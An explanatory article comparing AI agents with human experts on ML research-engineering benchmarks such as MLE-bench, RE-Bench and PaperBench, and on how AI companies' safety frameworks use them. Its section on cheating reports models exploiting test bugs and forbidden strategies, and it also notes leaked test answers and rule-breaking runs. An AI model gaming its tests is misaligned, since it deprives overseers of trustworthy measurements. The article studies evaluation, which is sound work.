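# How well AI systems do machine learning research engineering, compared with human experts

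## What is being measured, and what "better than a human expert" means

Machine learning research engineering is the practical work of AI research: writing training code, preparing data, running and debugging experiments, and improving measured results. Since 2024, several groups have tested how much of this work AI systems can do by themselves, and how they compare with people who do it for a living. The best-known tests are OpenAI's MLE-bench and PaperBench, and RE-Bench from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Whether an AI system is "better than a human expert" on such tests can depend on which humans it is compared with, how long each side worked, and how many tries the AI system had, details that people often leave out when they summarize the results.

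OpenVaccine, a 2020 contest on the competition website Kaggle, is a typical example of this work. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) includes it among its 75 tasks for AI systems. mRNA vaccines spoil because the molecule breaks apart, and entrants had to predict how quickly each position along a molecule would degrade. The organisers gave them some molecules with laboratory measurements to learn from, and others with the measurements withheld.

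Somebody taking this on first loads the data and finds out what is wrong with it (some of the measurements are far noisier than others). Then they pick a kind of neural network, write the code that trains it, and work out why the first run crashed or why its predictions are useless. They spend most of the remaining time trying changes, such as a different network, extra training data, or an average of several models, and keep whatever lowers the error. Then they hand in a file of predictions, and the organisers compute one error figure from it.

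Other people had already decided what to predict, why it mattered and which metric would define success. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Research engineering is mostly the second and third. Choosing a research question is a different skill and is tested differently. In one test the paper cites, a system sees two research ideas and has to predict which will do better on benchmarks.

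Judging results is another kind of skill. A researcher has to decide whether a small gain is luck, whether the competing method was set up fairly, and whether the line of work deserves another month. Engineering and research overlap, since an engineer makes dozens of small research decisions a day, and the people who look after large training runs rely on rules of thumb and improvised fixes. But existing benchmarks mostly test engineering, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out, so a high score is much weaker evidence about the rest of research.

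### Why AI companies track this skill

AI systems that are good at this work could help build their successors, which might be even better at it. A company could also run many copies at once, day and night, as long as it had enough computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think that a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces could limit how much this speeds up AI development, but they find at least some speed-up plausible.

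OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that lists capability levels and the precautions the company attaches to them. All three frameworks cover AI research, for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most direct, saying that automated AI research could by itself make every other threat on the company's list, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks would appear faster than the company's oversight could identify them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds the risk of theft, since anyone with enough computing power who stole a model capable of automating AI research could soon build far stronger ones.

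The levels themselves mix two quantities, how much of the staff's work AI can do and how fast AI progress is going.

| Company | Level defined by the work AI can do | Level defined by the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline. "Critical": a superhuman research-scientist agent | "Critical" also applies if a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
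| Google | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Anthropic | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | The rate of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |

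A test of engineering skill gives evidence about the middle column, but it bears on the right-hand column only through a long chain of further assumptions. Anthropic is careful about this distinction. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily have that effect.

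Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for earlier versions of all three frameworks, and Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) proposed *PaperBench* for the same purpose. The thresholds are no longer remote. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November the company had stated in a securities filing that it had met the current threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in existing ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published days earlier, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low,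 but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. OpenAI's levels may change soon, since the company was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Agents, scaffolds and the clock

A language model on its own only produces text. To train a neural network, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model tools, prompts it and controls when it stops. In the simplest setup, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A model that works through many steps this way without a person intervening is called an agent.

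Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues used one called AIDE, which was built for Kaggle contests. It keeps a branching tree of candidate solutions and prompts the model to improve them until time runs out or the tree holds 500. Two general-purpose scaffolds left more to the model, and their runs sometimes ended after only a few minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a poor score may be due to the scaffold. This matters for safety testing, which aims to find out what a model could do when used skillfully, so Google tries to give its models suitable scaffolding and plenty of computation when it tests them.

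Then there is the time budget, the total working time allowed on a task. Eight hours sounds like a definite quantity, but a tester can spend it on one eight-hour attempt or on four two-hour attempts, keeping the best. To compare these, testers use pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If they have recorded n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

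where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible set of k attempts, and the top counts the sets that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance of drawing nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success.

If one of four recorded attempts succeeded, then n = 4 and c = 1. For k = 2, there are C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs of attempts, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. For k = 1, the score is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Allowing a second attempt therefore doubles the score, although the agent's skill is the same. For a whole benchmark, testers average the scores over all the tasks.

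Whether an agent outperforms a human expert can depend on how the agent divides the same total time. In an invented example, the human succeeds in 50% of eight-hour attempts, while the agent succeeds in 40% of eight-hour attempts and 25% of two-hour attempts, each independent of the others. If the agent spends its eight hours on one attempt, it does worse than the human, 40% to 50%. If it makes four two-hour attempts instead, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, and it does better.

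Neither way of splitting the time is clearly the fairer one. An agent can forget everything and start afresh, and four copies can work side by side and finish in two hours. A person can do neither, and usually gains more from carrying on, because what they learn in the morning helps them in the afternoon. It would be odd to deny an agent an advantage it would also have in a real job. But using pass@k means assuming that somebody can tell which attempt worked. This is easy when the engineer can measure the result on the spot, such as how fast a program runs. When the score depends on data that the tester has held back, choosing the best attempt after grading gives the agent information that a person making one submission never gets.

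Giving an agent and a human expert equal hours doesn't equalize their effort or cost either. An agent types faster than any engineer, but a training run on the machine provided takes the same time for both.

### Which humans?

Testers compare AI scores with three kinds of human performance, called human baselines, and an AI that beats one baseline may not beat the others.

The most direct method is to recruit experts and give them the same task as the agent, with a similar time limit. RE-Bench does this, as does part of PaperBench, in which people with PhD-level training in machine learning spent up to 48 hours reproducing a paper and the best of three attempts counted. An agent that beats such a baseline is a better choice, on that task and over that length of time, than a specialist who is new to the problem. But engineers in a laboratory have usually worked with the same code for months,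 and an agent's lead over a newcomer may not carry over to them.

The comparison also depends on which people take part. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want testers to state their participants' skill level, and they warn that human performance is harder to reproduce than an AI system's, which makes comparisons across years less reliable. They also want a third group of people working with AI, alongside people alone and AI alone. Without that group, if the agent wins, we know only that it outperforms an unaided expert, not whether an expert working with the agent would do even better.

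Past entrants in a public competition are a cheaper baseline, because they have already done the work. Kaggle keeps the final ranking of each contest, so a tester can look up where an agent's score would have placed it. MLE-bench applies Kaggle's medal rules, under which the top tenth earn at least a bronze medal in a contest with 1,000 teams or more. How impressive a medal is depends on who entered the contest, and Kaggle entrants range from students to full-time specialists.

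The conditions also differ, with some favoring humans and others favoring agents. Human entrants typically had weeks or months, while an agent in MLE-bench has a day. Many contests also let entrants submit up to five times a day and see a score, while the agent learns only whether its file is valid. But as Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, agents can often use technology that did not exist when the contest ran, and the graders use slightly altered data. A medal is therefore good evidence that an agent can do competent work from start to finish, but poor evidence of how it would compare with the same entrants if they competed today with current tools.

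The hardest baseline is the best human result on record, such as the lowest error or the fastest training run anyone has achieved on a problem. An agent that beats it has made something new, and one such result may be better evidence that AI can advance AI research than many wins over recruited experts. But it doesn't show that the agent is the better engineer in general. Some records stand only because few people have tried to break them. An agent may also start from the record-holder's published code and add one improvement to years of other people's work, or it may need hundreds of attempts to find that improvement. Failing to beat a record is only weak evidence against an agent, since nearly every professional engineer would fail too.

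### Contamination and saturation

Tests built from old competitions and published papers have answers on the internet, and language models are trained on text from the internet. A model's score is contaminated if it is higher because the model saw the tasks or their solutions in training. Contamination makes comparisons with humans especially unreliable, because people who entered a contest in 2020 could not have read the winners' write-ups from 2021.

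Test designers can stop an agent from copying during the test. MLE-bench forbids looking up solutions online and writing predictions straight from memory, and it disqualifies code that is more than 60% similar to any of the 50 top public notebooks for the contest. PaperBench forbids using the original paper's code. Such rules can't remove what a model learned in training, so an agent may write new code and still rely on a partial memory of which technique won. There is no sharp line between this and ordinary expertise, because a good human engineer has also read many winning solutions. The best remedy is to use unpublished tasks, but these are expensive to make and work only while they stay secret.

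A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. Saturation is different from reaching human level, and either can happen first. Every system may score close to 100% on an easy test without matching an expert at anything hard, while an agent may pass the human baseline on a hard test with most of the scale still above it. The highest achievable score can also be below the nominal maximum if some tasks are faulty and can't be solved as written. The choice of score also matters, because when any medal counts as full success, an agent that barely earns a bronze in every contest gets the same mark as one that would have finished first in all of them.

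## Tests with a numerical score: RE-Bench and MLE-bench

In both RE-Bench and MLE-bench, a program computes a numerical score, so nobody has to read the agent's work and judge it. RE-Bench compares agents with recruited experts, and MLE-bench compares them with past Kaggle entrants.

### RE-Bench

Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench in 2024. The account of their study given here is second-hand, which is why it contains so few figures.

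The benchmark has seven open-ended tasks. Each has a goal, such as making a program run faster or reducing a model's error, and participants can keep improving their result until time runs out. Each task also has its own scoring function, which is code that converts the result into a number. Because the scores can measure different quantities, such as running time and prediction error, averaging them requires a common scale, and the choice of scale affects how much an improvement on each task counts.

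Agents led the experts when both had a short time budget and fell behind when both had a long one. The agents probably led early because they can write and test several variants while a person is still reading the code. After a few hours, the person has learned what is slow or broken in the program, and the agents of 2024 made poorer use of the extra time. People could therefore cite the same study to argue either that AI had overtaken research engineers or that it was still well behind them.

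Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles newer results on the seven tasks from logs that METR released for a later project. These results are pass rates, so they don't measure the same thing as the earlier results.

| Model | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Progress was less steady than it appears from these five models. GPT-5.2 passed 35% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 25%, both less often than the older GPT-5.

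The 9% in the first row cannot be converted into one of the 2024 study's scores. Those scores could take any value, whereas the compilation records each run as 1 or 0, so a run that barely reaches the pass mark counts the same as one that goes far beyond it. In the last row, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always reached the mark, but Stanford AIMS Lab lists no human results or time budgets. We therefore don't know how often experts would have reached it, or whether they would still pull ahead over a long day. The 97% may also rest on few runs, since the unrounded figure, 0.9744, is what 38 passes out of 39 would give. It still shows that the pass/fail version of the test is close to saturated.

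### Cheating, and an estimate between 11 and 270 hours

When a program computes the score, an agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the task. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses strategies that the task forbids. It normally counts such a run as a failure, but can only do so if it notices the cheating.

The problem became severe in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider set of software tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the set contains over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and that the time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended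 almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the data put almost no upper limit on the estimate.

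The estimate varies widely because there are few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Early in the year, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the set as nearly saturated. Relabelling a handful of runs can therefore move the result by hundreds of hours, and discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative tasks.

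None of the three treatments is fully satisfactory. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. It instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol by other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and by the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

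Other models also cheat. According to Metavert, METR found in May 2026 that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. The RE-Bench pass rates come from METR's logs for the same line of work, so their reliability also depends on how well METR detects cheating.

### MLE-bench in 2024

MLE-bench has many more tasks than RE-Bench. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues started from 5,673 finished Kaggle contests, dropped the community contests, which are less carefully vetted, and went through the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, covering images, text, sound, tables and other data. By their estimate, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of these, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for the other 15, not counting model training time.

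The standard for a medal depends on how many teams entered. A team earns at least a bronze by finishing in the top 40% if there are fewer than 250 teams, in the top 100 if there are 250 to 999, and in the top 10% if there are 1,000 or more. Gold is much harder to earn, and in a contest with 1,000 teams only the top 12 would get it. A medal rate near 100% would be extraordinary for a person. When MLE-bench came out, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests.

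The agent receives the contest's description and data, and has 24 hours on a machine with a single GPU. In October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold had the highest medal rate, at 16.9%. GPT-4o's rate was 8.7% in AIDE, and 4.4% and 0.8% in two general-purpose scaffolds.

These scores are long out of date, but the experiments around them help explain what limited the agents' performance. In 34.1% of contests, o1-preview won a medal with at least one of its eight attempts. This is an upper limit on how often it would have won a medal if it had submitted only the attempt it judged best.

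Extra time helped GPT-4o less. Extending its limit from 24 hours to 100 raised its medal rate to 11.8%, and it won most of those medals in the first couple of hours. The medal count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a winning solution with a worse one. GPT-4o's medal rate was 10.2% with two GPUs and 9.1% with none, neither clearly different from its usual result. Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read.

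The agents also crashed their runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk, and often submitted invalid files even though they could check them as often as they liked. They managed long jobs badly, which fits the RE-Bench finding that agents of that generation fell behind human experts when given long time budgets.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

Chan and colleagues looked for contamination in two ways. First, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest by averaging the probability it gave to each successive word fragment in the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Scores were no higher on the more familiar contests. Second, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the contest's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.5% of attempts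 with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

This is decent evidence that GPT-4o wasn't simply recognizing contests and reciting solutions, but it leaves more room for contamination than the near-identical figures suggest. The standard errors are 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the results can't rule out an inflation of about two points, nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's score. A model might also recognize the contest data, which stays the same when the description is disguised. Above all, the check covers only one model, from 2024, that rarely won anything. Chan and colleagues say that the check doesn't guarantee anything about later models, and that reuse of a winner's general strategy is hard to detect.

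Later agents can also get such strategies from sources other than the model's memory. In *AutoMLGen*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a library of techniques drawn partly from discussions of machine learning competitions, and it won medals in 36.4% of attempts in half the standard time. A 2024 test of one model's memory is therefore weak evidence about scores from 2026.

### How fair the human comparison is

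Agents have far less time than the human entrants had, but they have newer tools, which help much more in older contests. MLE-bench includes a 2013 contest on recognizing whale calls, for which an agent can download pre-trained networks that no entrant had. The advantage must be much smaller in the 2023 Vesuvius Challenge, which was about reading ancient scrolls. The medal rate is an average over both kinds of contest.

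Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends, which also complicates the comparison with humans. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth, and compared the agent's score on it with human scores on the original test set. They checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions scored about the same on both sets, so the comparison is probably reasonable on average.

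In a single contest, however, a tiny difference in score can decide who wins a medal. In one contest, which involves spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share the perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcomes of machine learning experiments, notes that even a score of 0.99996 is too low for a medal there, and reaches only the 87.7th percentile. The benchmark's maintainers list three more contests in which the top score is barely above the median. For such reasons, *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on the average percentile among human entrants, which also reflects progress too small to earn a medal. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, since one of the paper's search methods won gold twice as often as another but had an average percentile about ten points lower.

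### Medal rates since then

Medal rates have roughly quadrupled since 2024. The table's figures up to February 2026 come from the official leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain. The later ones come from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of its own agent and collects published results for others.

| Date | Agent | Language model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
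| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 61.3% |
| Aug 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 24 | 70.2% |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% |
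| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent | Same | 48 | 76.0% |

The table omits the highest score on the official leaderboard, 77.8%, which an agent called Disarray reached in February 2026. Its developers declared that it had used leaked test answers. The maintainers know of four contests in which the files supplied to the agent reveal the answers. Four contests are worth 5.3 points, so if those are the only leaks, Disarray would have scored about 72% without them, still the best result at the time. Declaring leaks is voluntary, so other entries may have benefited from leaks that their developers did not declare.

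Chen and colleagues also list an early 2026 score of 64.4% for Famou-Agent 2.0 running on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which they cite for this score, reports 43.56% for the original version, and the official leaderboard lists 59.6% for version 2.0 with an older Gemini model. The 64.4% score may come from a later run, but without a primary source it is safer to use 59.6%.

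Better language models explain only part of the rise. Famou-Agent gained 16 points between October and December 2025 while using the same model, so the improvement came from the scaffold or from how its developers ran it. Most of the 2026 entries also used more powerful GPUs than the original setup, and Chen and colleagues warn that their table is not a controlled comparison.

Agents also seem to benefit more from longer runs than they used to. PiEvolve, another entry on the official leaderboard, scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24, whereas GPT-4o had gained only 3 points from quadrupling its time. Pro² Agent won four more medals in a two-day run than in a one-day run, but it had only one run at each length, so some of the difference could be luck.

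Repeated attempts now help less, at least for one strong agent. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 contests (72%), barely more than its single-run average of 70.2%. For o1-preview, six attempts roughly doubled the rate. ScienceFlow's agent wins medals in nearly the same contests every time and fails in the same 21 or so, so another try would fix few of its failures. Those contests may be too hard, or a medal may be out of reach in a day. The agent also works quickly where it succeeds, winning medals in 35 contests within four hours.

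In its 48-hour run, Pro² Agent beat the median human entry in 84% of contests, won a medal in 70% and took gold in 25%. MARS+, an older agent, won more golds (34%) but fewer medals overall (63%). Pro² Agent's gains came mostly from turning failures into bronze and silver medals.

### OpenAI's revised version

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes MLE-Bench Revised, a 72-problem version of the test that is one of several OpenAI uses internally to measure whether models can help improve AI. OpenAI kept the most informative of the original tasks and replaced saturated or uninformative ones with problems from 2025 and 2026, including a contest on modelling living cells. Newer problems should reduce contamination, at least for models whose training data end before the solutions came out.

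Agents may now make up to three submissions and use each one's test-set score to improve the next. This is closer to the real contests and makes the task easier than the original, which gave agents no scores.

The scoring has changed even more. OpenAI first has AI produce a collection of strong solutions, using a scaffold that spends extra computation on each problem. It then runs the model under test without that scaffold and reports where its solution ranks within the collection. A model at the 50th percentile does as well as the median AI solution made with more computation. Dropping the crowded human leaderboards probably separates strong models better, but it also removes the human baseline. The percentile no longer shows how a model compares with Kaggle entrants, and a model with a low percentile might still beat all of them. If OpenAI rebuilds the collection with a better model, the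 same solution will get a lower score. Losing the human baseline is a pity because people and agents would have used much the same tools in contests from 2025 and 2026, making the comparison the fairest yet. OpenAI says the revised test is closer to saturation than the original, yet more informative.

### Medical imaging

Agents have done far worse in medical imaging, where human teams bring specialist knowledge. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) turned 20 medical imaging competitions into tasks for agents, and tested AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent on them with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against the human experts. The agents were capable by 2025 standards, and R&D-Agent with GPT-5 had won medals in 35% of attempts on MLE-bench.

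Kenia and colleagues blame gaps in both medical knowledge and engineering. Medical imaging involves long training runs, very large images and specialised data preparation. Medical subject matter alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In an MLE-bench contest on detecting cancer in tissue images, Pro² Agent's first experiment passed the gold threshold within two hours, at least on the agent's validation data. But that contest has less than 8 GB of data in a simple format. The human competitors may also differ, since people who enter a medical imaging challenge are more likely to work in the field than the average Kaggle entrant.

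How much of the gap remains is uncertain. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. The best medal rates on MLE-bench have doubled since R&D-Agent's GPT-5 entry, so newer agents would probably do better on the 20 challenges. But the 2025 agents' medal rates predicted their results in medical imaging very poorly, and today's higher rates come from the same 75 contests, so they may also be poor predictors.

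## Tests built from published papers: PaperBench and its successors

Recreating the experiments in a research paper takes a wider range of work than a Kaggle contest or a RE-Bench task, where the agent has one number to improve. The agent has to work out from the text what the researchers did, fill in what they left out, then build and run all of it. No simple formula can score the outcome, so PaperBench uses long marking schemes and an AI marker.

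### How PaperBench works

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for a talk or a "spotlight". They left out purely theoretical papers and any that needed several networked machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. PaperBench therefore doesn't cover the very large training runs that AI companies use to build their models.

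The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It can browse the web, but it must not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues found violations of this rule in 10 of their 646 runs and gave those runs zero. The agent has to write all the code itself, including a script that runs every experiment. The testers then copy the code to a fresh machine and run the script there, which makes it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent simply wrote into its files.

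An AI model then marks the work against a rubric that the agent never sees. Two engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors corrected it, a process that took several weeks per paper. The rubric is a tree. It splits the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, down to pass/fail criteria that an expert could each check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, of three kinds:

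- Code written (3,674 criteria): the source code appears to implement some part of the paper correctly.
- Code executed (4,076): the script actually ran a particular experiment.
- Result matched (566): the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Matching the results would be proof enough by itself, but it is hard, so the other two kinds give credit for partial progress.

Each criterion and branch has a weight based on its importance, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score. In an invented example, a paper presents a way of picking useful training images and reports that it works better than picking them at random.

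| Branch | Criterion | Kind | Weight within branch | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (weight 1) | Rates each image for usefulness | Code written | 3 | Yes |
| Method (weight 1) | Removes near-duplicate images | Code written | 1 | No |
| Main experiment (weight 3) | Trains a classifier on the chosen images | Code written | 1 | Yes |
| Main experiment (weight 3) | Training ran on all three datasets | Code executed | 1 | Yes |
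| Main experiment (weight 3) | Chosen images beat random ones | Result matched | 2 | No |

The method branch scores 3/4, or 75%, and the experiment branch scores 2/4, or 50%. The replication score is (1 × 75% + 3 × 50%) / 4, or about 56%. The agent scores more than half without reproducing the paper's one finding, so a replication score is not the share of a paper's findings that the agent confirmed.

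Even people may be unable to get a perfect score. Starace and colleagues wouldn't expect a paper's original code to earn one, because such code is often incomplete or has bugs. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an earlier attempt by one person to reproduce 255 machine learning papers from their text alone, which succeeded for 63.5% of them.

### The first scores

In the first tests, published in April 2025, each agent had up to 12 hours and one GPU. Most models stopped early, saying they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a second scaffold, which removed the option to stop and prompted the model to take one small step at a time.

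| Model | Could stop early | Had to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The change nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's, so which model scores higher depends on the scaffold. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored 6% or less in the first scaffold. On the fresh machine, the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. Many probably crashed or ran cut-down experiments, since Starace and colleagues estimate that replicating one of these papers would take an expert at least several days.

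### The comparison with people

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. The recruits made three independent attempts at each of four of the papers, and each person worked on papers they felt confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks with a GPU, like the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, Starace and colleagues graded the attempts, and only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

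On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. (The human attempt at the fourth paper ended at 24 hours.) o1 led early, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. People overtook it after 24 hours, much as they did in RE-Bench with long time budgets.

This is decent evidence that a good specialist could beat o1 on these papers, but three papers is a very small sample, and the human figure is the best of three attempts while o1's is an average of three runs. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole 15-point gap. Judging by how little o1's average score varied between runs, taking its best run on each paper might have added two to five points.

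The comparison leaves out the ordinary participant. Two of every three human attempts ended after a week, so nobody knows what those people would have scored in 48 hours, and some might have done no better than o1. Participants also used AI assistants, so the result compares people who had AI help with an AI working alone. On the other hand, the 48 hours included time when a participant's machine was training models overnight, so the human effort could have been far less.

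### How far to trust the marks

Marking one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues gave the job to o3-mini. To check it, they marked attempts at five papers themselves and compared the verdicts, using a measure called F1. F1 combines precision (of the criteria the marker passed, the share that the experts passed too) with recall (of the criteria the experts passed, the share that the marker also passed):

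F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The marker's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking and 1 for perfect agreement with the experts. Its marks differed from the experts' on about one criterion in six.

Over hundreds of criteria, wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out, but not fully when most of the work is bad. If a marker misjudged 17% of good items and 17% of bad ones, an attempt that deserved 20% would get about 30%. The real marker seems to be stricter than this with poor work, because otherwise o3-mini's own attempts could hardly have averaged 2.6%. Since the same marker graded people and agents, the ranking is probably more reliable than the scores. But Starace and colleagues tested the marker on attempts they had built for the purpose, not on ones designed to fool it, so an agent whose code looked convincing but didn't do what was required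 might score higher than it should.

Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus $66 per paper for marking. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, marks only the code, without rerunning it. o1 scored 43.4% on it, far above its score on the full test. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was just 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score (0.48² ≈ 0.23). Code-Dev may be useful as a quick first check, but a score on it is weak evidence of whether the code would run and give the right answer.

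### What has happened since

OpenAI has continued to run PaperBench on new models, using ten of the papers that don't need large data files. It reported in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that GPT-5 had the highest score of any of its models, and in December 2025 that GPT-5.2-Codex had set a new high. These agents worked on fewer papers and couldn't browse the web, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the launch results or with the human score of 41.4%. OpenAI still concluded, based on PaperBench and several other tests, that GPT-5.2-Codex was not equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer.

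The human comparison may never have been repeated. Gusev and Bernal Neira surveyed such tests in September 2026 and found no later PaperBench results of any kind, but they missed OpenAI's, so they could also have missed a new human comparison. A study in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) comes fairly close to a repeat. Five people made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, some by hand and some with an agent running GPT-5.4. But the study examined how people and agents work together, not whether the final answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether people or AI systems would score higher on PaperBench today.

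CORE-Bench, a related test in which agents are given the paper's original code and only need to get it working, gives some idea of the pace of progress. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the top score on its hardest tasks was 21% in 2024. A late-2025 model reached 78%, after which the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved. Writing the code from scratch is harder, but a human lead over o1 is very weak evidence that humans still lead the agents of late 2026.

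### PaperBenchX and the other sciences

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a similar test outside machine learning. Its 93 tasks come from papers in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry, materials and robotics. Each task covers one key claim instead of a whole paper. The agent gets the paper, a description of what to deliver, the specialist software that scientists in the field use, and a time limit of 4 to 72 hours. As in PaperBench, the testers rerun the work from scratch and mark it against a hidden rubric. They count a task as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%.

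OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten agents, with an average score of 59%, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks (14%). Seventy-one tasks were not fully reproduced by any agent. Claude Fable 5.1's average was within a percentage point of Astra's, even though it refused about 12% of the tasks, which an older Claude model attempted instead.

Agents scored lowest on the last stage, validation, which means analysing the output and showing that it supports the claim. On average they earned 43% of the marks for validation, compared with 63% for setting up the scientific model and 62% for running it. Validation matters because a simulation can run without errors and still describe the wrong physical system. In one task, on coupling light into a chip, Astra got full marks for running the model but only 42% for validation.

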